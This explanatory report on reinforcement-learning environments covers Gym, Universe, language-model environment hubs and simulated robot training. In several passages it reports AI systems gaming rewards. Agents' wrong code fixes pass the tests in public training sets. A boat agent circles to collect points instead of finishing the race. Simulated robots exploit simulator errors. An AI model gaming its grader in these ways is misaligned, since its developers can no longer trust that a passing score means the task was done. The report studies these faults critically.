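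An environment needs upkeep because it is a program. A simulator from 2016 may not run on a current operating system or version of Python, whereas a file of labelled images from that year still works. When an open-source project is abandoned, the usual remedy is that anyone can copy it and continue the work. This doesn't suit a benchmark, because results are comparable only if everyone uses the same version.

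The new maintainers also fixed a flaw in the interface. Gym's `done` flag did not clearly distinguish the task ending, as when the pole falls, from the time limit running out. Gymnasium returns a separate flag for each. Towers and colleagues explain that the difference matters to algorithms that estimate future reward. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, keeping a pole up forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. If the algorithm treats running out of time as a fall, it sets the value of the future to 0, even though the agent was balancing perfectly.

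The Farama Foundation argued that poor tools, more than poor algorithms, kept reinforcement learning out of wide use. Its evidence was that successes such as controlling a fusion reactor had generally needed teams of more than 15 specialists. But fragile algorithms would also explain the large teams, because if a change in network size can ruin a result, a project needs people who know which sizes work.

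### The same idea for language models

Prime Intellect opened its Environments Hub to the public in August 2025. Its announcement, *Environments Hub* (2025), explains that the company acted because start-ups were building environments to sell exclusively to a few large closed labs, which could leave open models further behind. In October 2025, Meta and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, launched a second project called OpenEnv, with a draft specification and its own hub (Hugging Face, *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together*, 2025).

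OpenEnv took `reset` and `step` from Gym. In June 2026 a committee that included Nvidia, Prime Intellect and Meta's PyTorch team took over coordinating the project. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) describes OpenEnv as "a protocol layer, not a reward framework". Users design the reward themselves, just as Gym's users designed their own agents.

Environments for language model agents also have to be run and reset differently. CartPole is a small calculation that runs inside the training program, and Towers and colleagues found that giving each copy its own process slows it down. A coding agent runs commands that nobody has checked, so builders put it in a container, an isolated set of files and programs, often on another machine. Resetting CartPole only requires drawing four random numbers, while resetting a coding task can require starting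 a fresh container, loading a particular version of a repository and adding the files for the task.

Doing this thousands of times at once is a serious engineering problem. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 106-billion-parameter model using more than 4,000 containers at a time for programming problems alone. With standard management software, a command that should have taken milliseconds took up to 2.5 seconds, so the company built its own system. The software-engineering tasks used over 20,000 stored container images with repositories already installed.

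The policy, a large language model, also moves out of the training program. It runs on its own group of processors and answers requests from many attempts at once. Prime Intellect's library therefore reverses Gym's loop. The environment receives a connection to the model, runs the whole attempt, and returns a record that includes the exact tokens the model produced and their probabilities, which the trainer needs for its update. Some attempts take much longer than others, so the trainer updates the model without waiting for all of them to finish. An attempt can begin under one version of the policy and finish under another, and the trainer discards attempts that span too many versions.

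The actions are calls to tools, such as a file editor or a search engine. Some OpenEnv environments offer these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing tools to models, so an agent can use the same ones in training and in real work.

When a container crashes or a grader times out, a carelessly written environment reports a reward of 0. If seven of eight attempts succeed and the eighth is going well when its container fails, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +0.38 and the crashed attempt −2.65. The update then most strongly discourages behaviour that was good. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes how an OpenEnv maintainer found this fault in a project that trained a model to paint, and fixed it by excluding the affected attempts. Senghaas and colleagues also exclude any attempt whose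 container fails.

No single interface has become standard yet. For *The ultimate guide to RL environments*, Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues (2026) built the same environment in six frameworks, including OpenEnv and Prime Intellect's, and concluded that the choice of framework affects convenience much more than what one can build. A common standard would save a lot of repeated work, but environments that follow it could still have poor tasks. In a calendar environment built for OpenEnv, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task named the exact calendar, and about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary language.

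### How many environments, and how good

The hubs grew fast. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) reported more than 400 environments after two months. The company's *Introducing Lab* (2026) reported more than 1,000 by February, from over 250 creators. In May 2026, Kolavi and colleagues counted over 4,000 MCP-compatible environments on Hugging Face, and several thousand more on the Environments Hub and OpenReward, a platform run by the company General Reasoning.

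Prime Intellect pays people to build environments, which Gym never did, with bounties from $100 to more than $5,000. Many of these bounties are for converting existing benchmarks or reproducing papers, so they add less new material than you would expect from their number. Only about 80 of the first 400 environments had reviewed implementations. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on a mix of seven environments, mostly built around existing collections of problems.

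Sharing matters more now than it did for Gym, because one language model can train on many environments together. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 147 OpenReward environments containing 2.2 million tasks. Their paper also gives the best evidence on the quality of shared environments. They report "teething problems with nearly all of the open environments" and made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the project. Sixty environments had revealed part of the reference answer to the model, and 34 had broken or wrongly graded tasks. General Reasoning had built most of the 147 itself, so the faults were not limited to volunteers' work.

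Faults in a public set of tasks also reach every environment that reuses it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) checked attempts that had passed their tests in SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, two public training sets whose formats Prime Intellect's software-engineering environments support. About 6.9% of the sampled passing attempts in SWE-smith and 5.4% in R2E-Gym were wrong fixes. Language models made the final judgements, and the SWE-smith estimate ranged from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on the reviewer.

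Rajan also had models write deliberately inadequate fixes for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software bugs. In 22% of tasks, a fix that behaved differently from the correct one passed the tests, and this rose to 58% when a stronger model wrote the fixes. Some of those differences are harmless, and the figures fall to 8% and 22% when counting only behaviour that the bug report described. The tasks came from two software projects, so the rates may not hold elsewhere, but the rise suggests that a grader good enough for today's policy may fail with a stronger one. OpenEnv's tools can check whether an environment follows the interface, but as of June 2026, automatic checks of an environment's quality and of how much a model learns from it were only planned.

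## OpenAI Universe and the attempt to make all software an environment

Each new game or simulator needed its own code before it could run in Gym. In December 2016, eight months after releasing Gym, OpenAI tried to remove that step. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) announced a platform on which an agent could use any program the way a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. Games, web browsers, spreadsheets and design software could all become environments without access to their source code.

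OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience of some programs to master unfamiliar ones quickly. Agents at the time started every task from scratch, and small changes could undo what they had learned. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo said of a network that had learned to navigate a 3D maze, "If you change the colour of the maze, the system is completely lost" (quoted in Scientific American's *Tech Giants Open Virtual Worlds to Bevy of AI Programs*, published the month Universe launched). OpenAI hoped that practice on a wide range of tasks would give an agent reusable strategies and knowledge of the world. It took ImageNet as its example, a collection of labelled photographs on which the error rate of image-recognition systems had fallen from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016.

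Jack Clark, who worked on the launch, wrote in *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI that the effort OpenAI had put into Universe suggested that "AI's new strategic battleground is about environments and computation". Fixed datasets had mattered most when researchers were training classifiers, but agents needed a large supply of rich worlds to act in. Other companies were also investing in environments. Microsoft had adapted Minecraft for AI research, DeepMind released a 3D world called DeepMind Lab in the same week as Universe, and Facebook had built tools for training agents on StarCraft.

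Emma Brunskill, a reinforcement learning specialist then at Carnegie Mellon University, was excited by Universe but doubted that it would lead to general AI. She told MIT Technology Review that agents learn by making many mistakes, but that an agent can't teach a million students badly in order to learn how to teach fractions (*New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer*, 2016).

### How a program became an environment

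Dusk Drive, a browser racing game, shows how Universe worked. OpenAI put the game in a Docker container so it would run the same way on different machines. When the container started, a control program opened the game's page in Chrome and clicked through the menus.

The container also ran a server for VNC, a standard protocol for operating one computer from another. The server sent the screen's pixels to the agent and received the agent's key presses and mouse movements. A separate connection carried rewards, diagnostic information, and commands, such as one to load a particular game.

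Agents interacted with Universe through the same `reset` and `step` functions as in Gym. An action was a list of keyboard and mouse events, such as pressing the up arrow, and a key stayed down until the agent released it. One program could control many copies of a game at once, and OpenAI designed the system for 20, each with a screen of 1,024 by 768 pixels at 60 frames a second. Reading every frame in full would have required moving about 3 gigabytes a second, so OpenAI wrote software that updated its stored image of each screen piece by piece.

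People already know how to use a screen, keyboard and mouse, so researchers could compare agents with human players and record demonstrations by saving the VNC traffic. But Universe had no access to a program's internal state, so it couldn't read the score from memory or save a game halfway through and return to that point, as researchers could with the Atari emulator.

### Scores read from the screen

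The first release had more than 1,000 environments, but only a few hundred supplied a reward, according to OpenAI's *universe*, the software's documentation. Of these environments, 1,000 were Flash games, which are small browser games, and 100 of those had rewards. The other environments with rewards included Atari games, which researchers already had, and 80 small web tasks.

Games were plentiful. OpenAI had looked through more than 30,000 Flash games and estimated that about ten times as many existed. Publishers including EA and Valve had permitted agents to play commercial games such as Portal, but OpenAI still had to connect most of these to Universe.

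Each game stored its score differently, so OpenAI read the number from the screen. Standard text-recognition software worked poorly on unusual fonts and moving backgrounds, so OpenAI trained a neural network to do it. This method didn't work for programs without a score. A spreadsheet doesn't display a number that rises when someone uses it well, so each spreadsheet task would need its own grader.

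Even a correctly read score could be the wrong reward. Later that month, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The player is supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to go in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) used this as an example of how intermediate rewards can change the best policy. A program that extracts scores from thousands of games can't detect this problem, because someone has to know what the player is supposed to do and check whether the points reward it.

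### No pause to think

The Atari emulator waits for the agent's next action, but Universe's programs kept running whether or not the agent was ready. OpenAI warned in its documentation that an agent could not take "thinking breaks". Researchers ran the emulator faster than normal speed, but Universe could not do this with an ordinary program. The table shows how long it takes to generate 200 million frames, the standard amount of training for one Atari game.

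| Set-up | Frames per second | Time for 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| One Atari emulator at full speed | 6,000 | 9 hours |
| One Universe environment | 60 | 39 days |
| Twenty Universe environments in parallel | 1,200 | 46 hours |

The gap was smaller in practice because Atari agents were slower than the emulator, and because an agent doesn't need to act on every frame. For the online game slither.io, OpenAI generally ran 32 copies at 5 frames a second, or 160 decisions a second. An Atari agent that acts on every fourth frame makes 50 million decisions in 200 million frames, which would take about three and a half days at that rate. Training in real time was therefore expensive, but possible for anyone who could pay for enough copies.

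Delay was a separate problem. Over the public internet, an image took about 110 milliseconds to reach the agent, the agent took 10 milliseconds to choose an action, and the action took another 30 to reach the game. The total of 150 milliseconds is nine frames at 60 frames a second. The delay fell to 80 milliseconds on a local network and 40 on a single machine. It also fluctuated, so the same key press could reach the game at a different moment on each attempt.

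OpenAI tested the system on Pong at four times normal speed. After an hour of training, its agent scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people playing the same version scored −11. OpenAI's *universe-starter-agent* (2016), which documents the agent's code, reports a training time of under two hours when the agent and the game ran close together in the cloud. The agent struggled to learn when only the game was in the cloud. On the ordinary emulator, with 16 copies learning in parallel on a large server, it needed no more than 30 minutes. In Neon Race, a Flash game, the agent reached 80% of the maximum score in one to two hours and the full score in about twelve.

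These results show that agents could learn through a remote desktop, at least in games with frequent rewards and simple controls. They don't show progress towards the main goal, because the agents were trained and tested on the same games. OpenAI promised a benchmark for transfer between tasks "in upcoming weeks".

### World of Bits

The web tasks were closer to useful work. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) described a platform on which agents complete tasks on websites with low-level mouse and keyboard actions. Crowdworkers wrote questions answerable on a particular site, then demonstrated how to find the answers. The researchers stored the web traffic so that agents could practise on offline copies of the sites.

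The copy avoided two problems with live websites, which change over time and whose operators do not want thousands of practice bookings. One early environment gave the agent the details of a flight and had it search for that flight on a recorded site. But a recording contains only the responses that the site sent at the time, so the copy could only approximate how the site would respond if an agent explored it in unexpected ways.

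The researchers also wrote 80 simpler tasks, called Mini World of Bits (MiniWoB), ranging from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in an imitation email program. Later researchers extended it to more than 100 tasks under the name MiniWoB++. A program generates variations of each task from a random seed, up to billions for a single task, and scores the result automatically.

Shi and colleagues reported that agents trained by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning could complete a range of web tasks. The agents still performed far worse than humans. Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) reported in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* that Shi's team had collected 17 hours of human demonstrations for MiniWoB, and that agents trained only to imitate them solved 5% more tasks than a random policy.

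Trial and error did so badly because random actions rarely earned a reward. Suppose a form asks for a five-letter surname and gives a reward only if the whole form is correct. An agent that presses letter keys at random will type the name correctly about once in 12 million attempts (26⁵), even after clicking on the right box. A person reads the name in the instructions and copies it. In most MiniWoB++ research, including most of Humphreys and colleagues' experiments, the agent received a list of the text strings the task required, so it only had to choose among them.

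Humphreys and colleagues returned to the original combination of imitation and reinforcement learning with far more data. They paid 77 people to record 2.4 million demonstrations of the 104 MiniWoB++ tasks, about 6,300 hours. Their agent matched average human performance across the tasks. Agents trained with only imitation or only reinforcement learning did much worse. The agent also learned more efficiently when it trained on all 104 tasks together than on each one separately. This is evidence of the transfer that OpenAI had hoped for, though only among small and similar tasks. The researchers had the resources for only one run per condition.

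Between 2017 and 2022, agents' scores on the MiniWoB tasks changed much more than the tasks themselves. Humphreys and colleagues concluded that the earlier attempts had mainly lacked enough human demonstrations.

### The retreat to console games

OpenAI dropped Universe in 2018 and directed its users to Gym Retro, which runs games for old consoles. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) announced an increase from about 100 Atari and Sega games to more than 1,000 games for machines such as the Sega Genesis and the Nintendo Game Boy. The new platform did not include browsers or ordinary software, but it avoided most of Universe's technical difficulties.

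*Gotta Learn Fast* (2018) explains how Gym Retro turns a game into an environment. An emulator runs the original game, and each attempt begins from a saved state, such as the start of a level. One file lists the memory locations of values such as the score, and another uses those values to define the reward and when an attempt ends. Gym Retro therefore didn't need a remote desktop, or a neural network to read the score.

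In Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, agents got stuck in loops, earning points quickly and ignoring the rest of the game, much like the boat in CoastRunners. Standard algorithms did very well at games such as Gradius, where each enemy shot earns points and survival depends on fast reactions. They struggled with games that had sparse rewards or required planning more than a few seconds ahead. OpenAI expected the full collection to require techniques nobody had developed yet.

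OpenAI also held a competition, the Retro Contest, on a narrower version of Universe's original goal. Agents trained on some levels of one game, Sonic the Hedgehog, and were tested on levels they had not seen. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that agents struggled to generalise from the Sonic benchmark's few training levels, and that progress was hard to measure.

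### What was missing

Universe had slow and unreliable connections, few rewards, and agents that knew nothing about the programs they were using. Any of these could have held it back. Willison reproduced Karpathy's three criteria for an environment, and Universe met only one of them. It could restart a program, but it was inefficient, and most of its environments had no reward.

Karpathy had worked on Universe's web-page agent, and came to think that the project was "way too early". In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said that an agent that presses keys and clicks at random gets rewards too rarely to learn from them, so more computing power would mostly be wasted. A network first needs the internal representations that come from pretraining on text, so developers now build computer-using agents on top of language models.

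Shunyu Yao, a researcher who began building language-model agents in 2019, reached a similar conclusion. His *The Second Half* (2025) divides reinforcement learning into algorithms, environments and prior knowledge. Researchers had concentrated on algorithms for decades. OpenAI then turned to environments with Gym, World of Bits and Universe, but never came close to solving web navigation. Yao thinks prior knowledge was what was missing, and that researchers should have prioritized the three in the opposite order.

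Both accounts benefit from hindsight. They leave out that in 2016 OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, told MIT Technology Review that an agent would need to apply prior knowledge to do well on Universe. OpenAI expected agents to acquire this knowledge by practising in many environments, but most of it eventually came from text. The two explanations of the failure are harder to separate than they seem, because a much larger collection of environments might in principle have supplied the missing knowledge.

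Technical problems alone can't explain Universe's failure. Gym Retro ran games directly and read scores from memory, yet agents still failed when rewards were sparse and had trouble with new Sonic levels. Missing rewards don't explain the web results either. Every MiniWoB task had an automatic reward and a program that generated new versions of the task, but reinforcement learning from scratch still did badly.

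The best evidence that prior knowledge matters comes from an experiment that varied it and kept the tasks the same. In *From Pixels to UI Actions*, Shaw, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained a network to operate web pages from screenshots alone. The network had first learned to predict a page's simplified HTML from a screenshot with parts hidden. They then trained it to imitate human demonstrations and compared it with a version trained without the first stage. Scores run from 0 to 100.

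| Benchmark | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 59 MiniWoB++ tasks | 17.1 | 66.5 |
| WebShop, an imitation shopping site | 1.1 | 46.7 |

Without pretraining, the network did badly on MiniWoB++ even with nearly a million usable demonstrations. This comparison is close to the test described at the start of the report, except that it varies prior knowledge and holds the environments fixed. Because it used imitation, it doesn't measure how much pretraining helps reinforcement learning. The pretraining also taught the network to interpret web pages specifically, which is narrower than the general knowledge of language that Karpathy and Yao had in mind.

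Humphreys and colleagues' agent reached human level without a pretrained language model, but it had two substitutes for prior knowledge. It could read each page's underlying structure and text as well as the screenshot, so it avoided much of the problem of learning to read a screen. Without the structure and text, its performance fell by 75%, as Shaw and colleagues point out. It also learned what people do next from millions of demonstrations. Both substitutes are expensive or unavailable for most software.

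Prior knowledge was not enough, however. Yao used GPT-2, an early language model, as the starting point for an agent that played text adventures. The agent still needed millions of steps to improve at one game, and what it learned didn't transfer to others. Yao thinks this was because the agent could only choose game commands, and that knowledge from text became useful across games once agents could also reason in words before acting.

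Environments also became more useful once agents began with relevant knowledge. Shaw and colleagues let their pretrained agent search through possible actions in MiniWoB++ and trained it on the successful attempts. After two rounds and 826,000 episodes, the agent outscored human crowdworkers. This search relied on the same actions always having the same results, which Universe's fluctuating delays would have prevented. Furuta, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 401,000 MiniWoB episodes and then applied it to Mind2Web, a collection of tasks from real websites. The model beat GPT-4 and another agent built from the same family of pretrained models in every category, which suggests that practice on simple artificial pages can carry over to real ones.

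For web tasks in 2016, a lack of prior knowledge probably held agents back more than a lack of environments. A hundred more MiniWoB tasks would have done little for an agent that couldn't read the instructions. The evidence for this is weaker in games. The Sonic results suggest a shortage of training levels, and nobody tested whether an agent trained on a much larger set of games would have learned to transfer its skills.

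### Unfamiliar environments in 2026

Universe is no longer in use, but language-model agents now operate ordinary software through the same interface of screenshots, mouse movements and key presses. Practising on live websites is still difficult, a problem Dwarkesh Patel's essay described.

The other half of OpenAI's goal was to master unfamiliar environments quickly. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests this fairly directly. Its small games come without instructions, so the agent must work out the rules and the goal by exploring. At the launch, people could solve all of the games, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% with the standard set-up, so the way a model connects to an environment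 still makes a large difference.

This is much closer to what OpenAI wanted in 2016 than anything Universe produced. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from pretraining and how much from practice in other environments, because today's models have had a great deal of both. The test is also easier in one respect, because ARC-AGI-3's games are turn-based. A model can reason at length before each action, which would have been impossible in Dusk Drive.

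## Simulated robots and the gap to real ones

Like the programs in Universe, a physical robot runs only in real time. It also breaks, and after a failed attempt someone may have to pick up whatever it dropped before it can try again. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, estimated that deep reinforcement learning could require thousands of hours of practice on a robot, and warned that random exploration can be dangerous on hardware. Choosing an algorithm's settings multiplies the practice time, because each new setting needs another round. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, taught a real legged robot to walk, but only by designing an algorithm that needed few trials and little tuning.

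Most researchers moved the training into simulation, where a fall does no damage. But a policy that works in simulation often does much worse on the real robot. Roboticists call this drop in performance the sim-to-real gap or reality gap.

### Google's grasping robots

In an early large-scale project on real hardware, Google used between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time to collect more than 800,000 grasp attempts in two months (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016, *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*).

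The researchers chose a task that was easy to reset and score. Each arm reached into a metal bin of household and office objects, and the bin's sloped sides kept objects from getting wedged in the corners. If the gripper's fingers didn't close fully, the robot was probably holding something. To detect thin objects, the robot also compared pictures of the bin before and after opening the gripper. People only had to switch the system on and occasionally change the objects.

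The arms began with random movements, which succeeded 10 to 30% of the time. A neural network learned to predict from a camera image whether a proposed movement would lead to a successful grasp, and the robot used these predictions to choose its movements. In tests on unfamiliar objects, it failed on 17.5% of its first 30 grasps while emptying a bin, compared with 50.8% for a hand-designed system. A network trained on about the first eighth of the data failed on 47.5%. The later training attempts were also longer and mostly better aimed, so the amount of data wasn't the only difference.

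Even with all the arms combined, Google collected only about 13,000 attempts a day. The grippers wore down unevenly. Because every attempt took place on a flat surface, Levine and colleagues did not expect the skill to carry over to shelves or narrow spaces. Most tasks are also harder to reset than a bin of objects.

### What a physics engine computes

A physics engine is a program that calculates how objects move. MuJoCo, which Gym used for its running and hopping tasks, treats a robot as a set of parts connected by joints. The equation it solves is

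M a + c = τ + Jᵀ f.

Here a is the acceleration of the joints, and M describes how the robot's mass resists it. The term c covers gravity and the effects of rotation, τ covers forces such as those from motors and springs, and f is the force at each contact, which Jᵀ converts into forces on the joints.

At each step, MuJoCo uses the joint angles to work out where every part is and finds the parts that touch. It calculates the motor forces and the acceleration they would cause if nothing were touching. It then solves for the contact forces, corrects the acceleration, and moves the simulation forward, usually by a few milliseconds.

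Contact between objects is the hard part of simulating robots. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of its documentation, explains that the standard equations for rigid objects with friction can be extremely slow to solve exactly. MuJoCo instead lets objects overlap slightly and pushes them apart. As a side effect, an object can start to slip only if it also moves slightly away from the surface. The chapter argues that this is realistic for soft materials, and that rigid contact is only an approximation too. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* describes the same compromise in a newer simulator, which allows small violations of the rules of contact to take larger time steps without becoming unstable.

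Simulated shapes also cause errors. MuJoCo's standard collision methods need convex shapes, so the gap in a mug's handle is filled in unless someone builds the mug from smaller convex pieces. Contact also magnifies tiny errors, since a slight difference in position can decide whether a block catches on a fingertip or slides past it.

Other errors come from the model that the user gives the engine, which may have the wrong friction or mass. A basic simulation also leaves out the delay before a real motor responds and the backlash, or play, in its gears when they change direction. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) therefore treats the gap as many separate gaps. Policies can also exploit a simulator's mistakes. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) mentions simulated robots that took shortcuts through spaces they should not have been able to cross.

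### Domain randomisation

Tobin and colleagues tried to bridge the gap with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator so much that the real world may look like one more variation. An alternative is to measure the robot and adjust the simulator until the two match, but they considered this slow and error-prone, and it can't correct for effects that the simulator leaves out.

They tested the idea on a neural network that had to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. It learned from labelled examples rather than rewards. For each training image, a program placed the object at random, added as many as ten other objects, and covered everything in random colours, gradients or checks. It also varied the lighting and the camera's position. The images looked nothing like a real room, but the simulator could label each one with the object's exact position.

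On real images, the network's average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy depended on the variety of the training images. It fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 random textures, and a network trained without the extra objects had an average error of 7.2 cm when they were present, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method.

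### Turning a block

OpenAI applied the same idea to physics. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to turn a block in the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a robot hand with five fingers. The hand had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because its 24 joint movements were hard to control.

The policy had to turn the block to a target orientation and then received a new target. If d is the angle between the block and its target, the reward at time t was

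rₜ = dₜ − dₜ₊₁,

with 5 added for reaching the target and 20 subtracted for dropping the block. The policy therefore got feedback on every movement instead of only at the end. Turning the block back and forth earned nothing overall, so the policy couldn't collect points in a loop like the boat in CoastRunners.

Each episode used different physics. Masses varied from half to one and a half times their measured values, and friction varied by 30% either way. The researchers also added delays, backlash and small random pushes to approximate effects that MuJoCo did not model. They did not give the policy the hand's touch-sensor readings because they could not simulate those well.

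A policy that knows neither the friction nor the block's weight can estimate them from what happens as it moves the block. OpenAI gave the network a memory for this purpose. In 80% of cases, the memory's contents after five seconds of simulated handling showed whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

The variation increased the simulated experience the policy needed to do equally well in simulation from about 3 years to about 100. In real time, training went from 1.5 hours to 50 hours on 6,144 processor cores and 8 graphics processors.

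The researchers then tested policies on the real hand, running ten trials of each. A trial ended after 50 successful turns, a drop, or 80 seconds without reaching the target.

| Training simulation | Median turns on the real hand | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All variation | 13 | 18.8 |
| No noise in the observations | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No variation in physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| No delays, backlash or other added effects | 2 | 3.5 |
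| No variation or added effects | 0 | 1.1 |

The researchers alternated between the policies during testing so that changes in the hand's condition wouldn't favour one of them. The comparison is strong evidence that the variation helped, even with so few trials. The best policy in the table still did better in simulation, where its median was 50 turns.

The hand often broke during the experiments. A policy trained to turn a ball managed only a few turns in a row, possibly because OpenAI had not varied any settings related to rolling. MIT Technology Review's *An AI-driven robot hand spent a hundred years teaching itself* (2018) called the hand far too clumsy for a factory or warehouse.

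### The Rubik's cube

People had chosen the ranges of variation manually, and the ranges soon became unsuitable. OpenAI reran the same policy a year later, after changing the robot hand and its surroundings, and the median number of turns fell from 13 to 2.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated the choice of ranges. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, gives each physical property a lower and an upper limit. Both limits start at the value measured on the real robot, so the property does not vary at first.

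To test the upper limit for friction, for example, the program sets friction to H, draws every other property at random from its current range, and runs the policy. After enough runs, it averages the number of successes. It raises H by a fixed amount if the average is above a high threshold, and lowers H by the same amount if the average is below a low one. It adjusts the lower limit, L, in the same way but in the opposite direction. The ranges therefore widen only as fast as the policy learns to succeed in them, which makes the method a curriculum. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

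OpenAI compared the manual and automatic methods on the block. Both policies trained for just under 14 days with the same algorithm, settings and computing power. In simulation they did about equally well, with means of 42.5 and 40.5 turns. On the real hand, the manual version had a median of 1 turn and the automatic version 11.5. This is one of the few older experiments that come close to the test described at the start of the report, because only the range of environments differed and the researchers measured performance on the real robot.

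For the Rubik's cube, an ordinary program chose which faces to turn, and the policy only carried out the moves. This was still much harder than turning a block, because a face jams if its neighbours are slightly out of line. Researchers tested each policy ten times on a sequence of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. The sequence scrambled a solved cube, which is as difficult for the hand as solving a scrambled one. In most tests, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces.

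| Training | How the system tracked the faces | Mean successful moves | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual variation, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic variation, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic variation, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic variation, months, widest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
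| Same policy as the row above | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The full sequence is about as hard as the puzzle gets, because very few scrambled cubes need 26 quarter turns. The best policy completed it in only two of ten trials.

After two weeks of training, automatic variation worked better than manual variation, but neither policy got halfway. The successes came from a run of several months that used 64 graphics processors, 29,440 processor cores and about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The researchers also improved the simulator and changed the network during that time, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from wider ranges alone.

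The networks that interpreted the camera images also relied on random variation. Without it, the error in the cube's estimated orientation was 4 degrees in simulation but 129 degrees on real images. With it, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

The policy also adapted during each attempt. In simulation, its average time to flip the cube fell by about 1.6 seconds, to 4 seconds, over the course of an attempt. When researchers erased its memory, it slowed down and then recovered. On the real hand, it could still make several moves when the hand wore a rubber glove or had some of its fingers tied together.

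### Physics on graphics chips

Few research groups could use tens of thousands of processor cores for months. In OpenAI's set-up, ordinary processors calculated the physics while graphics processors trained the network, so data had to move between them. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator from the chip company Nvidia that runs both the physics and the training on one graphics processor and can simulate thousands of robots at once.

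| Task in simulation | Earlier set-up | Isaac Gym on one graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a block 20 times in a row, policy without memory | 30 hours on 6,144 cores and 8 graphics processors | Under 1 hour |
| Turn a block 37 times in a row, policy with memory | About 17 hours on the same cluster | About 6 hours |
| Animated human figure imitating recorded movements | About 30 hours on 16 cores | About 6 minutes |

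On one chip, Isaac Gym simulated the hand at up to 150,000 steps a second. Each step covered a sixtieth of a second, so it ran at up to about 2,500 times real time. OpenAI's cluster generated about two years of experience per hour, or about 17,500 times real time. The cluster was therefore about seven times as fast, but the single chip matched several hundred of its processor cores.

The shorter training times for the block must then also have another cause. The Isaac Gym policies probably learned from much less experience, with a different reward and a different way of controlling the fingers. Their simulation also left out delays and backlash. That omission would have made it harder to transfer the policies to a real hand, which Makoviychuk and colleagues did not try.

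Better evidence comes from a walking robot. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, in under 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Earlier projects had needed 12 to 120 hours to train robots to walk over difficult ground. The team trained the policy on 4,096 simulated robots at once and collected about 147 million time steps, equal to 34 days of continuous walking by one robot.

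The simulated robots started on easy ground. A robot that walked off its 8-metre square moved to a harder one, with higher stairs or a steeper slope, and a robot that covered less than half the required distance moved back to an easier one. Robots that passed the hardest level went to a random one so that the policy would still work on easier ground. Gym's `done` flag didn't distinguish running out of time from falling, a flaw that Gymnasium later fixed. Rudin and colleagues had to work around it, and the total reward rose by 10 to 20% when their algorithm made the distinction.

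To prepare the policy for the real robot, they varied the friction of the ground, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the simulated robots at random. They used a neural network to predict the behaviour of the motors, which were too complex to model by hand. The real robot walked up and down stairs without further training. They limited its speed to 0.6 metres a second because its map of the ground was often inaccurate, which caused problems at higher speeds.

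### Which skills transfer

By 2026, walking was the clearest success for simulation. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real robots without further training. Policies for handling objects usually need some real data.

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) explains part of the difference. Builders can often correct errors in a simulated robot's shape or joint limits by measuring the real robot more carefully. Errors in friction, backlash, delay and the way soft objects bend are harder to correct. A walking robot has most of these problems too, but its contact is mainly between its feet and the ground, and it can recover from a small slip, whereas a robot plugging in a cable may fail if it is off by a millimetre.

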